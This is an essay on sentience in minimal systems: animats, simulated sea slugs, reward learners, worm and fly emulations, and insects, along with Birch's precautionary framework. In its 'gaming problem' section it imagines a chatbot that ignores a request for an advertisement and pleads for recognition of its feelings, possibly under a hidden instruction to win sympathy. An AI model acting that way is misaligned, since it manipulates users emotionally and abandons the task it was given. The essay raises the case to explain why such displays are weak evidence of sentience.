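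Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) argue in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* that integrated information theory's choice of Φ is partly arbitrary, because other measures also fit the principles from which the theory starts. They add that no experiment can settle whether two neurons are conscious. Researchers can compare a person who sees a masked image with one who doesn't, but they have no such comparison for two neurons.

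That point also weakens the small network argument. There is no direct evidence either way about whether two connected neurons feel anything, so the argument depends on a strong intuition that they don't. Most people share that intuition, but it is less secure for a few hundred neurons, the size of the worm's nervous system.

### Using the argument to test theories

Doerig and colleagues turned the small network argument into one of four tests, which they applied to 13 theories of consciousness. Another test is whether a theory can be applied to systems other than people. Passing one of these tests can make it harder to pass the other. For example, higher-order theories require the brain to represent its own states. If any second stage of processing counts as such a representation, the theory implies that a two-stage computer program is conscious. If the representation has to be a thought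 in the ordinary human sense, the theory can't be applied to an octopus until someone specifies which features of human thought matter.

Doerig and colleagues want supporters of a theory that fails a test to say openly whether they accept that small networks can be conscious and, if they don't, to explain what is missing. They do not want to discard every theory that fails.

The "unfolding argument" is an objection to theories that tie consciousness to how a system is wired. Mathematically, a feedforward network can imitate the inputs and outputs of a recurrent one to any degree of accuracy. Integrated information theory implies that the recurrent network is conscious and its imitator isn't, although both would give the same answers in any experiment. Defenders of the theory have published replies. They can point out that the difference in wiring is physical and that researchers can examine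 it, but they can't use behaviour to show that it matters to consciousness.

### Evolved networks that catch falling blocks

Computer scientists have evolved pairs of networks that come close to this situation. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) describes simulated agents called animats, which play a game similar to Tetris. Each animat has two sensors, two motors and at most four other elements, all of them on-off switches. Blocks drift sideways as they fall, and the animat moves left or right to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its wiring is fixed during its lifetime. The researchers started with 100 animats whose elements were unconnected, copied the more successful ones with random mutations, and repeated this for 60,000 generations. They ran the whole process 50 times for each version of the game.

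In the easiest version, animats had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Thirteen of the 50 runs produced an animat that never made a mistake. Six of these animats had elements that affected one another in a loop, which gave them some integrated information. The other seven had no integrated information. They had memory, because single elements could feed back on themselves, but this kind of feedback isn't integration under the theory.

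Harder games favoured integrated networks. When the blocks to avoid were only two units wide, the animats could no longer distinguish the block sizes with a single sensor reading, and 16 of the 22 perfect animats had integrated networks. In the hardest game, which required the most memory, all eight animats that scored above 90% had them. *Consciousness* (2014) cites earlier experiments, in which animats found their way through mazes, as an explanation of why consciousness evolved. This explanation works only if integrated information is consciousness. Without that assumption, the experiments show that loops are an efficient way to store memories when a network has few elements.

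Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compares two of the animats that played the easiest game perfectly. An observer could say that both "try" to catch small blocks, but Albantakis argues that only the integrated one is an entity for which anything could have meaning. But its core has only two elements, which could at best distinguish "this way" from "that way", or "same" from "different".

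Nothing in the animat corresponds to pain or pleasure. The game labels some blocks as dangerous, but a collision does no damage during an animat's life, and the animat doesn't learn from it. If integrated information theory is right, the integrated animat has a trace of phenomenal consciousness, but there is still no evidence that it is sentient.

### A simulated sea slug that gets addicted

Other researchers have deliberately given simple agents something like pain. *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* describes Cyberslug, a program based on the circuit that the predatory sea slug *Pleurobranchaea californica* uses to decide whether to approach or avoid what it smells. Gribkova, Catanho and Gillette (2020), in *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision*, extended Cyberslug into ASIMOV, which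 adds signals for pain and for the experience of reward.

The simulated slug meets harmless prey, noxious prey and a drug that is very rewarding but has no nutritional value. Each has its own smell, and the slug learns what to expect from each smell. A variable called appetitive state combines the smell, what the slug has learned about it, hunger, pain and recent reward. When this variable is high enough, the slug turns towards the smell instead of away from it. Pain and reward suppress each other.

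Gribkova and colleagues tested the slug's response to pain by holding it in place and applying a painful stimulus to one side:

- A very hungry slug turned towards the stimulus, while a better-fed one turned away.
- After a reward like the one from the drug, slugs turned towards the stimulus even when they were less hungry.
- During withdrawal from the drug, slugs turned away however hungry they were.

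The slug also develops tolerance. Repeated rewards weaken its reward circuit, so it needs the drug more often to get the same effect. When Gribkova and colleagues took the drug away, the slug went into withdrawal and ate noxious prey more readily. When they brought back the drug with its smell but without the reward, the slug immediately resumed eating it and only gradually stopped.

If simulated parts count, ASIMOV arguably meets six of the eight criteria for pain. It detects harm, combines different kinds of information, and connects these two functions. A drug changes its response to harm, it trades harm off against food, and it learns by association. Under the 2021 rule, meeting six criteria counts as "strong" evidence of sentience, and true crabs met only five. ASIMOV also seeks out the drug, but it does so because it has learned to expect a reward, not because it is in pain.

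Gribkova and colleagues describe the program as a minimal model with simple learning and no memory of particular events, and they don't present it as sentient. The variable its programmers named "pain" is a number that reduces another number. The program's success supports Dawkins's claim about simple machines.

### Learning from reward

Many artificial agents learn by reinforcement, which means that they adjust their choices according to a number called the reward. The simplest ones keep an estimate of how good each action is and update it after every attempt:

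new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose an action brings a reward of −8 and the learning rate is one half. The agent's estimate of the action's value starts at 0 and falls to −4, then −6, then −7, and the agent soon chooses a different action. ASIMOV uses a similar rule to learn about smells.

This one line is enough to produce learned avoidance. If the programmer defines the reward as food minus injury, the agent will also trade food off against injury. On Paul and Mendl's definition of affect, one could call a reward of −8 a punisher and say that it induces a negative state.

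The minus sign on an artificial agent's reward may mean very little. If an agent must always choose between an action that brings −8 and one that brings −2, we can add 100 to both rewards and to its starting estimates, and it will make the same choices between 92 and 98. We therefore can't tell from its behaviour whether it is choosing the less bad of two punishments or the better of two treats. If it could also do nothing, we could find out which actions it prefers to doing nothing, but that would still be a comparison between numbers. With animals, we at least have independent evidence of what damages or nourishes them.

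### Agents built to fit a theory

Some researchers build small agents to match a particular theory of consciousness and then remove parts to see what changes. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) compared a feedforward agent with others that had a memory, a small global workspace, or a workspace and a "self-model" that monitored it. The workspace had four slots of 16 numbers each. The agents learned by imitating an expert program rather than from rewards.

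When Phua disabled the self-model, the agent performed its task about as well as before, but its confidence no longer matched how often it was right. Phua compares this to blindsight. When the workspace was disabled, the agent's access to information collapsed. Doctors can assess unresponsive patients by stimulating the brain and measuring how complex the response is, since conscious brains respond in more complex ways. On a similar measure, the agent with a workspace had a less complex response than the simpler agents, so a marker that works in people may give the opposite result in software.

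Phua says that none of the agents is conscious. They also have nothing resembling good or bad feelings, so even someone who thought a tiny workspace was enough for consciousness would have no reason to call them sentient.

The agent in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) comes closer to affect. Sanyal based it on the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory that sensation began when responses to stimuli started to loop back on themselves and outlast their causes. One version has only this loop, while another also keeps a "body budget" that harm depletes and pleasant sights replenish. This version's valence measures how close the budget is to its target, and its arousal reflects how surprising and demanding the situation is.

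In one test, Sanyal made each agent touch a hazard once, took the hazard away, and recorded what the agent planned to do over the next 200 steps. The agent with valence and arousal remained cautious for 90 steps, while the agent without them remained cautious for 5. Researchers look for similar persistence in frightened flies. However, the agent's code penalizes moving forward when arousal is high, so Sanyal had largely written the caution into the program. Sanyal doesn't claim that the agent is conscious and presents the work partly to show that such signs are easy to engineer.

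| System | Criteria for pain that it arguably meets | Theories of consciousness that it arguably fits |
|---|---|---|
| Animat with a loop | None, except perhaps integration | Integrated information theory |
| ASIMOV | Six of eight | Simple versions of recurrent processing |
| Simple reward learner | Associative learning, and trade-offs if the reward combines benefit and harm | None |
| Sanyal's agent with valence and arousal | Detecting harm, integration, a link between the two, and perhaps trade-offs | Simple versions of recurrent processing and Humphrey's theory |
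| Phua's agent with a self-model | None, except perhaps integration | Simple versions of global workspace and higher-order theories |

No system does well in both columns, but nothing obvious prevents an engineer from combining ASIMOV's pain signals with Phua's workspace. The resulting program would still be small, and it would satisfy far more of the requirements than any of these agents does now.

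### Copying a worm or a fly

In an emulation, researchers try to reproduce an animal's nervous system neuron by neuron and see what it does, rather than building in particular signs of feeling. The OpenWorm project has been trying to do this for *C. elegans* since 2011. In 2014 its members connected an early version to a Lego robot, with a sonar sensor in place of the worm's sense of touch and motors in place of its muscles. Stimulating the robot's "nose" made it stop, and stimulating its food sensor made it move forward, though nobody had programmed it to behave in any particular way.

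Birch had hoped that a full emulation would soon follow, but none had by the end of 2023. One obstacle was a lack of money. Another was that a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the next or how experience changes those effects, and it leaves out much else. For example, it doesn't show the processing that takes place inside single neurons. When the worm steers towards a smell, one part of a neuron's long fibre tracks the position of the swinging head, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two. The diagram also omits the tyramine signal behind the worm's trade-off between food and danger, because that signal doesn't travel through a direct connection.

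Partial models have improved since then. In 2024 a team in Beijing simulated 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and used them to guide a simulated body towards food. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used a new wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain to simulate nearly all its neurons in a very simplified form. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, neurons involved in feeding became active, as they would in a real fly. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had used a model of this kind to control a simulated fly body.

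Connecting the brain to a body is progress, but Shiu and colleagues' model did not include learning or hunger. A fly emulation with the same limits couldn't reproduce most of the behaviour that makes people wonder whether flies feel anything.

### Sentience without intelligence

Birch thinks a complete emulation of an animal should be taken as seriously as the animal itself. If an emulated insect behaved in all the ways that make real insects sentience candidates, he would treat it as a sentience candidate too. He doesn't yet consider *C. elegans* a sentience candidate, so a perfect emulation of the worm wouldn't be one either.

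An emulated fly couldn't pass any test that relied on language, and Birch worries that people would therefore dismiss the possibility that it was sentient. They might make the opposite mistake with a chatbot, which can seem to have feelings because it uses language well.

His argument is strongest for an emulation that copies the mechanism and then produces the animal's behaviour without being adjusted to do so. Builders may have to guess the strength of many connections, and they can do this by adjusting them until the simulation behaves like the animal. The more they rely on this method, the less we can learn from the resemblance. For example, a fly emulation that grooms a damaged antenna because its neurons work like a fly's is more interesting than one whose builders adjusted it until it groomed.

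### Does feeling need a living body?

Anil Seth doubts that even a perfect emulation of a brain would feel anything, because he thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and on his account feelings are closely tied to how the brain monitors and regulates the body. Just as simulating a storm doesn't make the computer wet, simulating a fly's brain might not produce any feeling.

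Whether the comparison works depends on what feeling is. If feeling consists in processing information in the right way, as many theories of consciousness assume, an emulation could have it, just as a simulated calculator really does add. If feeling depends on metabolism or some other physical property of living cells, the emulation would model it without having it, just as simulated rain isn't wet.

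Giving the system a robot body wouldn't satisfy Seth's requirement, because a robot can run out of power but doesn't have to keep rebuilding itself to exist. Sanyal's "body budget" wouldn't satisfy it either, because the budget is only a number and nothing happens to the computer when it falls.

Herzog and colleagues suggest that the small network argument also applies to views that link consciousness to biological tissue. It applies to the view that living tissue is sufficient for consciousness, because DishBrain's neurons were alive, and so is a severed spinal cord. It doesn't apply to the claim that life is necessary but not sufficient, though defenders of that claim still have to say which feature of living things matters and why a sufficiently detailed simulation couldn't have it.

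Birch accepts that sentience might depend on very small-scale processes that an emulation could leave out while still reproducing all of an animal's behaviour, but he doesn't think this justifies ignoring the emulation. Suppose someone gives a fly a 30% chance of being sentient and, independently, thinks it equally likely that feeling does or doesn't need a living body. They should then give a perfect emulation of the fly a 15% chance. Someone certain that a living body is necessary would give it zero.

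### When a system has read the criteria

Chatbots raise a different difficulty, which Birch calls the gaming problem. A system games a criterion when it lacks the underlying capacity but shows the expected sign because people treat it as a sign. Engineers at Imperial College London built robotic patients that show pained expressions when someone presses on them, so that doctors can learn how much force to use. A visitor who didn't know this might be horrified, although nobody meant to deceive them. The expressions are not evidence of pain, because the engineers programmed the robots to make them.

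Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of feelings and how people react to them, so they can produce a convincing account of misery. Birch imagines asking one for an advertisement for a soldering iron and getting a plea to recognise its feelings instead. He would count this as weak evidence of sentience at most, because a hidden instruction to win the user's sympathy could explain it.

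The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested testing systems that have had no access to writing about consciousness. If such a system came up with the idea of a mind leaving its body, that would be harder to dismiss. Birch replies that nobody could remove every relevant passage from a language model's vast training text, and that a model trained on no text would have no abilities to test. He recommends looking inside the system for the kinds of processing that theories of consciousness describe.

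A tiny network has read nothing, so it can't imitate human accounts of feeling, but a very simple mechanism can be enough to produce a behavioural sign of sentience. Birch's solution for language models is to look inside them, since their behaviour is impressive but we don't know what is going on inside. This doesn't settle the question for ASIMOV, because we already know exactly what is going on inside it. It seems too simple to be pain, but no accepted theory specifies how much more would be needed.

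People who build small agents can also game the criteria by programming in each item on the list. Evolved agents are less open to this suspicion. Birch imagines virtual creatures about as complex as fruit flies that evolve for thousands of generations in a realistic simulated world. If they began to tend their injuries and avoid places where they had been hurt, without copying any real animal, he would regard them as sentience candidates. The animats are a long way from this, but their integration emerged in a similar way, since the researchers selected them only for catching and avoiding blocks.

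### Checking a system for indicators

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, including Birch, proposed checking the inner workings of AI systems for 14 indicators drawn from several theories of consciousness. These include recurrent processing, a workspace with limited capacity that broadcasts to other parts of the system, monitoring of the system's own perceptions, and learning from feedback in order to pursue goals. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but even all 14 would not prove that it is conscious. Butlin and colleagues adopted the working assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, so someone who agreed with Seth would give the results much less weight.

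The method deals fairly well with gaming by language models because it relies on how a system works rather than on what it writes. It also partly deals with the small network argument. Two connected neurons would score very low because they have recurrence but almost none of the other indicators. A simple reward learner has a basic form of goal-directed learning. Phua's agent with a self-model would score higher than either because Phua built it around two of the theories that supplied the indicators.

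The judgement then depends a lot on how strictly an assessor reads each indicator. Sanyal matches parts of the agent to the indicators for recurrence and prediction, but calls them "design signposts" and warns that each part is only a minimal version of what the theory describes. Butlin's group read the indicators strictly when it considered Perceiver, a Google DeepMind system in which different kinds of input compete for a central store. Other researchers had described the store as a global workspace, but the group was sceptical, partly because Perceiver sends its output to one chosen module instead of broadcasting it to all of them.

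A strict reading of the indicators excludes most of the tiny networks, but the assessor must still decide how much memory, monitoring or broadcasting is enough. The theories don't specify an amount, and their evidence comes from human brains, which have a lot of all three. A faithful fly emulation would be easier to score because it should have the same indicators as a fly's brain. An assessor who doesn't know whether flies have a workspace wouldn't know whether the emulation has one either, but could examine its parts to find out.

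## Where to draw the line, and when to act

An assessor who has counted a system's indicators of sentience still has to decide how many are enough. There may be a sharp boundary between things that feel and things that don't, or feeling may fade out gradually, in which case people have to choose where to draw the line. Insect farmers and fishmongers have to act before this is settled, so they also need a way to decide how much evidence should change what they do.

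### Descartes's three options

In 1646 René Descartes discussed the minds of animals in a letter to William Cavendish, the Marquess of Newcastle. Veit and Huebner (2020), in *Drawing the boundaries of animal sentience*, find three options in it:

- No other animal is sentient, because only language gives good evidence of sentience.
- Some animals are sentient, because their behaviour is too flexible to explain mechanically.
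- All animals are sentient, because their bodies work in similar ways, and they differ in sentience only as they differ in complexity.

On their reading, Descartes included only humans because he rejected the other two options. He rejected the third because it would include oysters and sponges, and the second because any cut-off would be arbitrary and something that felt nothing might behave just as flexibly.

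The letter, which *René Descartes (1596-1650) on Animal Minds* (2004) reprints in part, is about thought and souls rather than pain. Descartes conceded that animals' organs are similar enough to ours to suggest some less perfect kind of thought. But he argued that if they thought as we do, they would have immortal souls, and there was "no reason to believe it of some animals without believing it of all". The last step of his argument is still a problem, though few scientists now worry about animals' souls. Anyone who thinks that bees feel because they make trade-offs has to explain why the roundworm, which also makes them, is different.

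Veit and Huebner think the mistake is to look for a cut-off at all. The abilities that researchers use as evidence are scattered across the evolutionary tree in overlapping branches, and no single feature picks out all the sentient animals and no others. Veit and Huebner suggest considering a minimal form of sentience in every animal, then studying how it differs in quality, intensity and complexity. Veit (2022) likewise describes sentience as varying in richness, and returned to the argument on 30 November 2026 in *Where Does Sentience Begin?*

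This is good advice for studying octopuses, where the interesting question is what kind of experiences they have, but it is less helpful for the simplest organisms. If abilities are scattered, researchers will struggle to find a boundary with their present markers, but there could still be one. "Every animal" is also a boundary, and an odd one, because it includes sponges, which hardly move, and excludes slime moulds, which make trade-offs. Birch took the opposite view in 2020, writing that nature does contain a line between things with experiences and things without, and that evolutionary biologists face the challenge of finding it.

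### A light switch or a dimmer

Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, points out that people in this debate often conflate separate claims. Lee uses "sentience" to mean phenomenal consciousness and compares it to a light. A light with an ordinary switch is either on or off, while one with a dimmer can also vary in brightness, either smoothly or in fixed steps. Whether the boundary of sentience is vague is a separate question. "Tall" is vague and comes in degrees. "Scientist" is also vague, since some people are neither clearly scientists nor clearly not, but one person can't be more of a scientist than another.

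| View | What it would mean for a roundworm |
|---|---|
| All or nothing, with a sharp boundary | It is conscious or it isn't. If it is, it is no less conscious than a person, though its experiences may be far simpler. |
| Degrees, with a sharp boundary | It may be much less conscious than a person, but there is a definite answer to whether it is conscious at all. |
| A vague boundary | There may be no fact of the matter about whether it is conscious. |

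Lee leans towards a sharp boundary between sentient and non-sentient. If there is barely anything it feels like to be a worm, there is still something. He is wary of degrees of sentience. Experiences can be more or less intense, long, complex or precise, and one animal can have a wider range of them than another, but it is unclear how to combine these differences into an amount of sentience. He recommends discussing each difference directly, which would prevent the common mistake of confusing a 10% chance that a worm is sentient with a worm being 10% as sentient as a person.

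The case for a vague boundary starts from the gradual differences between organisms. In *Borderline Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) lists four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp boundary lies somewhere along an apparently continuous range of systems, or some systems are borderline cases. He argues that if consciousness is part of the ordinary natural world, we should reject the first three.

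A sharp boundary looks strange when one tries to place it. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a fruit fly's brain has about 140,000. A series of imaginary nervous systems could lead from one to the other by adding one neuron at a time. If the fly is conscious, the worm isn't, and the boundary is sharp, then at some step a single extra neuron makes an unconscious system conscious.

A defender of the sharp boundary can reply that some natural changes are abrupt, as when water freezes. Integrated information theory predicts an abrupt change, because one new connection can turn a one-way chain of neurons, which is unconscious according to the theory, into a loop. Theories based on broadcasting or monitoring have no obvious point where consciousness would suddenly begin, because a brain could broadcast or monitor information partially. Schwitzgebel makes the same argument about artificial systems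 in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*. An engineer could build a workspace that makes information available to only some of a system's processes, and such a system might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

Most of the resistance to borderline cases of consciousness comes from the difficulty of imagining one. A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* gives a reason for each side. A dim light is still definitely a light, which suggests that faint consciousness is still definitely consciousness and that only our knowledge of other minds is uncertain. But if consciousness is physical, there seems to be good reason to think that consciousness itself has borderline cases. Schwitzgebel's 2021 blog post *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* argues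 that anyone who tries to imagine a borderline state ends up imagining a definite experience, because asking what it is like already assumes one. The failure to imagine a borderline case is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

That seems right, so Schwitzgebel has the better argument if consciousness is a biological property like digestion. Sentience could also be vague even if consciousness is not. For example, a worm might definitely have an experience of copper that is neither clearly unpleasant nor clearly neutral.

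Probabilities are harder to use when some cases may be borderline. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that worms definitely feel, a 30% chance that they are a borderline case and a 60% chance that they definitely don't. If borderline feeling counts for nothing, the figure to use is 10%. If it counts for half as much as definite feeling, the figure is 25%. No fact about worms could show which figure is right, because that depends on how much we should care about borderline cases.

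### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

The law has to draw a line even if sentience has no sharp boundary in nature, just as it sets an age of adulthood although people mature gradually. Yeates argues that how much evidence to require for legal protection is partly an ethical decision, which scientists can't make for policymakers. Someone also has to decide what to do while the evidence is inconclusive. In 1992 Britain's Animal Procedures Committee gave cephalopods "the benefit of the doubt" in laboratory research. Decapods were not given the same benefit, and were treated as insentient by default until better evidence arrived.

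Birch begins his case for caution with a human patient, Kate Bainbridge. At 26, she developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed that she was unconscious, so they didn't explain her feeding tube or treat her as someone who might need pain relief. When she could later communicate through a keyboard, she described how frightening it had been, especially when they suctioned her mouth, and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Birch concludes that nobody should presume that feeling is absent where it could realistically be present. This lesson applies less well to worms, because doctors knew that Bainbridge had been conscious before her illness, and she could later describe what she had felt, which no worm will ever be able to do.

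In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch recommends replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with "Is it a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither?" Both terms have a two-part definition.

A system is a **sentience candidate** if the evidence

- implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the system, and
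- is rich enough to identify risks to its welfare and to design and assess precautions.

A system is an **investigation priority** if it falls short of this, but

- further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and
- human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

The second part of each definition is easy to overlook. An animal could be fairly likely to be sentient and still not be a candidate, if nobody knew enough about it to say what would help. A worm on the sea floor that people never disturb would not be an investigation priority, however strongly its behaviour suggested sentience.

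| Birch's 2024 classification | Animals |
|---|---|
| Sentience candidates | All adult vertebrates; adult octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; adult decapods of the suborder Pleocyemata, which includes crabs, lobsters and crayfish; adult insects |
| Investigation priorities | Decapods of the suborder Dendrobranchiata, which includes many farmed prawns; insect larvae; spiders; gastropods (snails and slugs); nematodes (roundworms) |

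Neither list includes slime moulds or plants. The roundworm is listed as a priority, which is appropriate because it arguably meets three or four of the eight criteria for pain, but its behaviour also has many simple explanations.

Becoming a candidate doesn't give an animal any particular protection. It obliges people to consider what precautions would be proportionate to the risk. Birch wants informed panels of citizens to debate this, because scientists have no special authority over how much a society should spend on a possible harm. He gives the panels four tests for any proposed measure, known as PARC:

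- permissibility in principle: whether the measure is acceptable at all, given people's values
- adequacy: whether it does enough to reduce the risk
- reasonable necessity: whether it goes further than it needs to
- consistency: whether it fits with how we treat similar risks

Birch's suggestions range from bans to licensing. He thinks it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming, and to ban boiling sentience candidates alive without stunning them first. For insect farming, he proposes a licence that depends on following a code of good practice and, where necessary, paying for the research behind it. The licence would apply to companies that farm investigation priorities as well as candidates.

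### What "realistic possibility" means

The New York Declaration of 2024 states that there is at least a "realistic possibility" of consciousness in insects, among other animals. Its signatories, who numbered nearly 600 by late 2026, add that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal. The declaration concerns consciousness, so someone could sign it and still doubt that anything feels good or bad to a fly.

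Neither Birch's definition nor the declaration assigns a probability to "realistic possibility". British intelligence analysts use the phrase for a chance of roughly 40% to 50%. Birch's book reproduces their scale, but he seems to use the phrase more loosely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it a realistic possibility that the midbrain is enough for simple experiences, and added that one doesn't have to think this likely. He also said he would give no single theory of consciousness more than a 50% chance of being correct.

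Because the definition sets no number, people who put the chance that bees feel at 15%, 40% or 70% can all agree that it is realistic and move on to what to do about it. But they can also disagree about whether 3% is realistic, and the definition doesn't provide a way to settle that.

### Why five criteria out of eight?

In 2021, Birch's team proposed a more precise rule, under which animal welfare law should treat an animal as sentient if it meets at least five of the eight criteria for pain. The obvious objection is that the threshold of five is arbitrary.

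Defenders of the figure compare it with the United States' decision in 1970 to extend its Animal Welfare Act from a handful of species to warm-blooded animals in general, including birds. Based on research published by 1969, mostly on pigeons, birds would have met only three of the eight criteria. Nobody had tested whether birds made trade-offs between harm and reward, tended their injuries or valued painkillers, and the evidence for nociceptors was still mixed. Adult flies and cockroaches now meet six. If Congress was right to protect birds on weaker evidence, it is hard to object to a stricter standard for insects.

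One objection is that birds needed less evidence because they seemed likely to be sentient before anyone tested them. Defenders of the precedent reply that behaviourism was still influential in 1970, and that many scientists thought consciousness needed a neocortex or language. This reply is only partly convincing, because although many scientists may have regarded pigeons as automata, surely even more thought the same of cockroaches. The American law also left out birds in farming and research, where protection would have cost the most. So the precedent supports cheap precautions for insects better than it supports expensive ones.

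The defenders would also change the count so that clearly failing a criterion weakens the case for precautions, but being untested on it does not. They suggest weighting the criteria too. For example, valuing painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the available points. An animal with strong evidence of learning and weak evidence of valuing painkillers would then score 1.5 out of 3 on those two criteria. The weights are somewhat arbitrary, but anyone who disagreed with them could try others and see whether the animal still passed.

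Evolutionary relationships could fill some of the gaps. Nobody has looked for nociceptors in fleas or scorpionflies, but it is reasonable to infer that fleas have them, because these two groups are the closest relatives of flies and every insect studied so far has at least some of the genes for detecting harm. The same reasoning can also count against an animal. Most of the evidence on bees, wasps and ants comes from fairly large social species, but most species in their order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. If a trait is easily gained and lost during evolution, a bumblebee could have it while most of its relatives do not.

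The defenders expect these changes to affect which precautions are appropriate for insects, not whether any are. Making a law requires stronger evidence than deciding to be careful. Adamo doubts that insects feel, but she reports taking precautions with the insects in her laboratory.

### Ten million larvae

These ideas apply to insect farming, a business with several start-ups in Britain. Birch (2024) explains in *Insect welfare matters and the UK can lead the world* that the plan is to raise insects on human food waste and grind them up to replace soya in feed for larger animals. Many farms sell larvae, which Birch lists as investigation priorities rather than sentience candidates.

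Suppose a farm kills larvae in batches of ten million, using a method that takes ten minutes, and could switch to one that is almost instant. These figures are invented because nobody has good ones. The switch would not benefit the larvae if they feel nothing, but if they do feel and the ten minutes are unpleasant, it would spare them about 1.67 million hours of suffering per batch.

To compare this with a more familiar case, suppose that an hour of it is a thousandth as bad as an hour of similar distress in a chicken, and that people would willingly pay £10 to spare a chicken that hour. The most that the switch is worth is then

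number of larvae × hours each × intensity × £10 × probability of sentience

which comes to about £167 per batch if the probability is 1% and £3,333 if it is 20%. A switch that cost £100 would be worth making at either probability, and one that cost £10,000 would be worth making at neither. At £1,000, the decision depends on the probability.

| Intensity compared with a chicken's distress | Most worth paying per batch at 1% | Most worth paying per batch at 20% |
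|---|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | £17 | £333 |
| One thousandth | £167 | £3,333 |
| One hundredth | £1,667 | £33,333 |

How intensely an animal could suffer matters as much as the probability that it is sentient. Someone who gives larvae a 1% chance of sentience but thinks their suffering could be a hundredth as bad as a chicken's should give their welfare more weight than someone who puts the chance at 20% and the suffering at one ten-thousandth as bad. Debates about insects are mostly about the probability, even though there is some evidence about that and almost none about intensity.

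The number of larvae matters only when the cost doesn't rise in proportion to it. If a new machine costs £1,000 per batch whatever the batch size, using it on a batch ten times as large is ten times as worthwhile. If the faster method costs an extra hundredth of a penny per larva, a farm with ten million larvae pays £1,000 and a farm with a hundred million pays £10,000, so the method is worthwhile for both farms or for neither.

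The calculation also leaves out the kind of risk involved. If the ten million larvae belong to one species and are the same age, most likely either all of them can suffer or none can, so a 1% chance doesn't mean that 100,000 of them are suffering. The farm would be paying for a 1% chance of preventing something on a very large scale and a 99% chance of achieving nothing. Some people would pay extra to avoid a small risk of a moral disaster, while others would resent a cost that is almost certainly wasted. Multiplying the numbers together implies that both attitudes are mistakes, which isn't obvious.

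On the same figures, research can be worth paying for even when a precaution isn't. With an intensity of one thousandth, the £1,000 switch breaks even if the probability that larvae feel is 6%, so someone who put it at 5% would keep the old method. If a study could settle the question for certain, there would be a 5% chance of learning that the switch was worth £16,667, a net gain of £15,667. The study would therefore be worth up to £783 per batch. No study will be that decisive, but a large farm kills many batches, so the benefit of even modestly better evidence would add up. Birch's second category describes roughly this situation.

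It also matters whether anyone can tell which method is kinder. The experiments on fruit-fly larvae give researchers some idea of what larvae try to escape. Without such knowledge, a farm might pay for a change that made things worse.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous numbers

A more demanding policy would drop the two categories and take account of any non-negligible probability of sentience. The philosophers Irina Mikhalevich and Russell Powell come close to this. They prefer to err on the side of false positives, because wrongly treating an animal as insentient can cause a great deal of suffering, while the opposite mistake does little harm. Veit and Huebner quote and endorse this argument.

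The worry is that very small organisms are so numerous that they would outweigh everything else. A human body contains roughly 40 trillion bacteria. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of sentience, the expected number of sentient bacteria in one person would be 40 million, 20 times the expected number of sentient larvae in the batch at a 20% chance. A course of antibiotics would begin to look like a mass killing of sentient beings, even though nobody has any real reason to choose one in a million as the probability.

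Birch argues that precaution needs positive evidence in favour of one action over another. He imagines someone who forbids antibacterial soap on Tuesdays, on the grounds that it causes bacteria unbearable pain, but allows it on Wednesdays. We can't prove that bacteria feel nothing, but this person is unreasonable because nothing suggests that the soap is any better for bacteria on Wednesdays. The same applies to more serious proposals. If we have no idea what is good or bad for a bacterium, a tiny chance that it feels gives us no reason to do one thing rather than another.

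This works well for bacteria but less well for roundworms. A square metre of soil can hold more than a million roundworms, so at a 1% probability of sentience, the expected number of sentient beings in a garden of 100 square metres could be a million. Researchers have evidence about what worms avoid, such as copper and concentrated fructose, but they don't know whether digging a flower bed leaves the worms in it better or worse off over their lives. At least until somebody finds out, the second part of Birch's definition of a candidate keeps the worms from dominating the decision.

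Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some level, such as one in a thousand. But any such cut-off treats nearly identical cases differently, and an organism just below it could exist in vast numbers. A better reason not to multiply very small probabilities by very large numbers is that we can't estimate the probabilities. Most people could say whether they find sentience more likely in a bee than in a worm, but nobody can tell whether an organism's chance of sentience is one in a million or one in a billion, and that difference changes the answer a thousandfold. The larvae example mostly avoids this problem because people can use evidence to argue about even its lower figure, 1%.

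### Does the framework include too much?

Birch's candidates include every adult insect, and people kill insects constantly by spraying crops, driving cars and hanging up treated mosquito nets. Yeates notes that wrongly attributing sentience could needlessly limit people's legitimate use of things that feel nothing. If health officials stopped controlling mosquitoes out of concern for the insects, people would die. Both points count against Mikhalevich and Powell's claim that false positives do little harm.

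Birch's framework doesn't require giving up malaria prevention. Birch counts suffering as gratuitous only if the activity that causes it is indefensible or the people responsible haven't taken proportionate precautions. Preventing malaria is plainly defensible, so the duty would be at most to choose the less painful of two equally effective methods. Heather Browning and Walter Veit similarly drew on animal welfare science in 2020 to suggest ways of improving invertebrates' lives that would not be excessively demanding.

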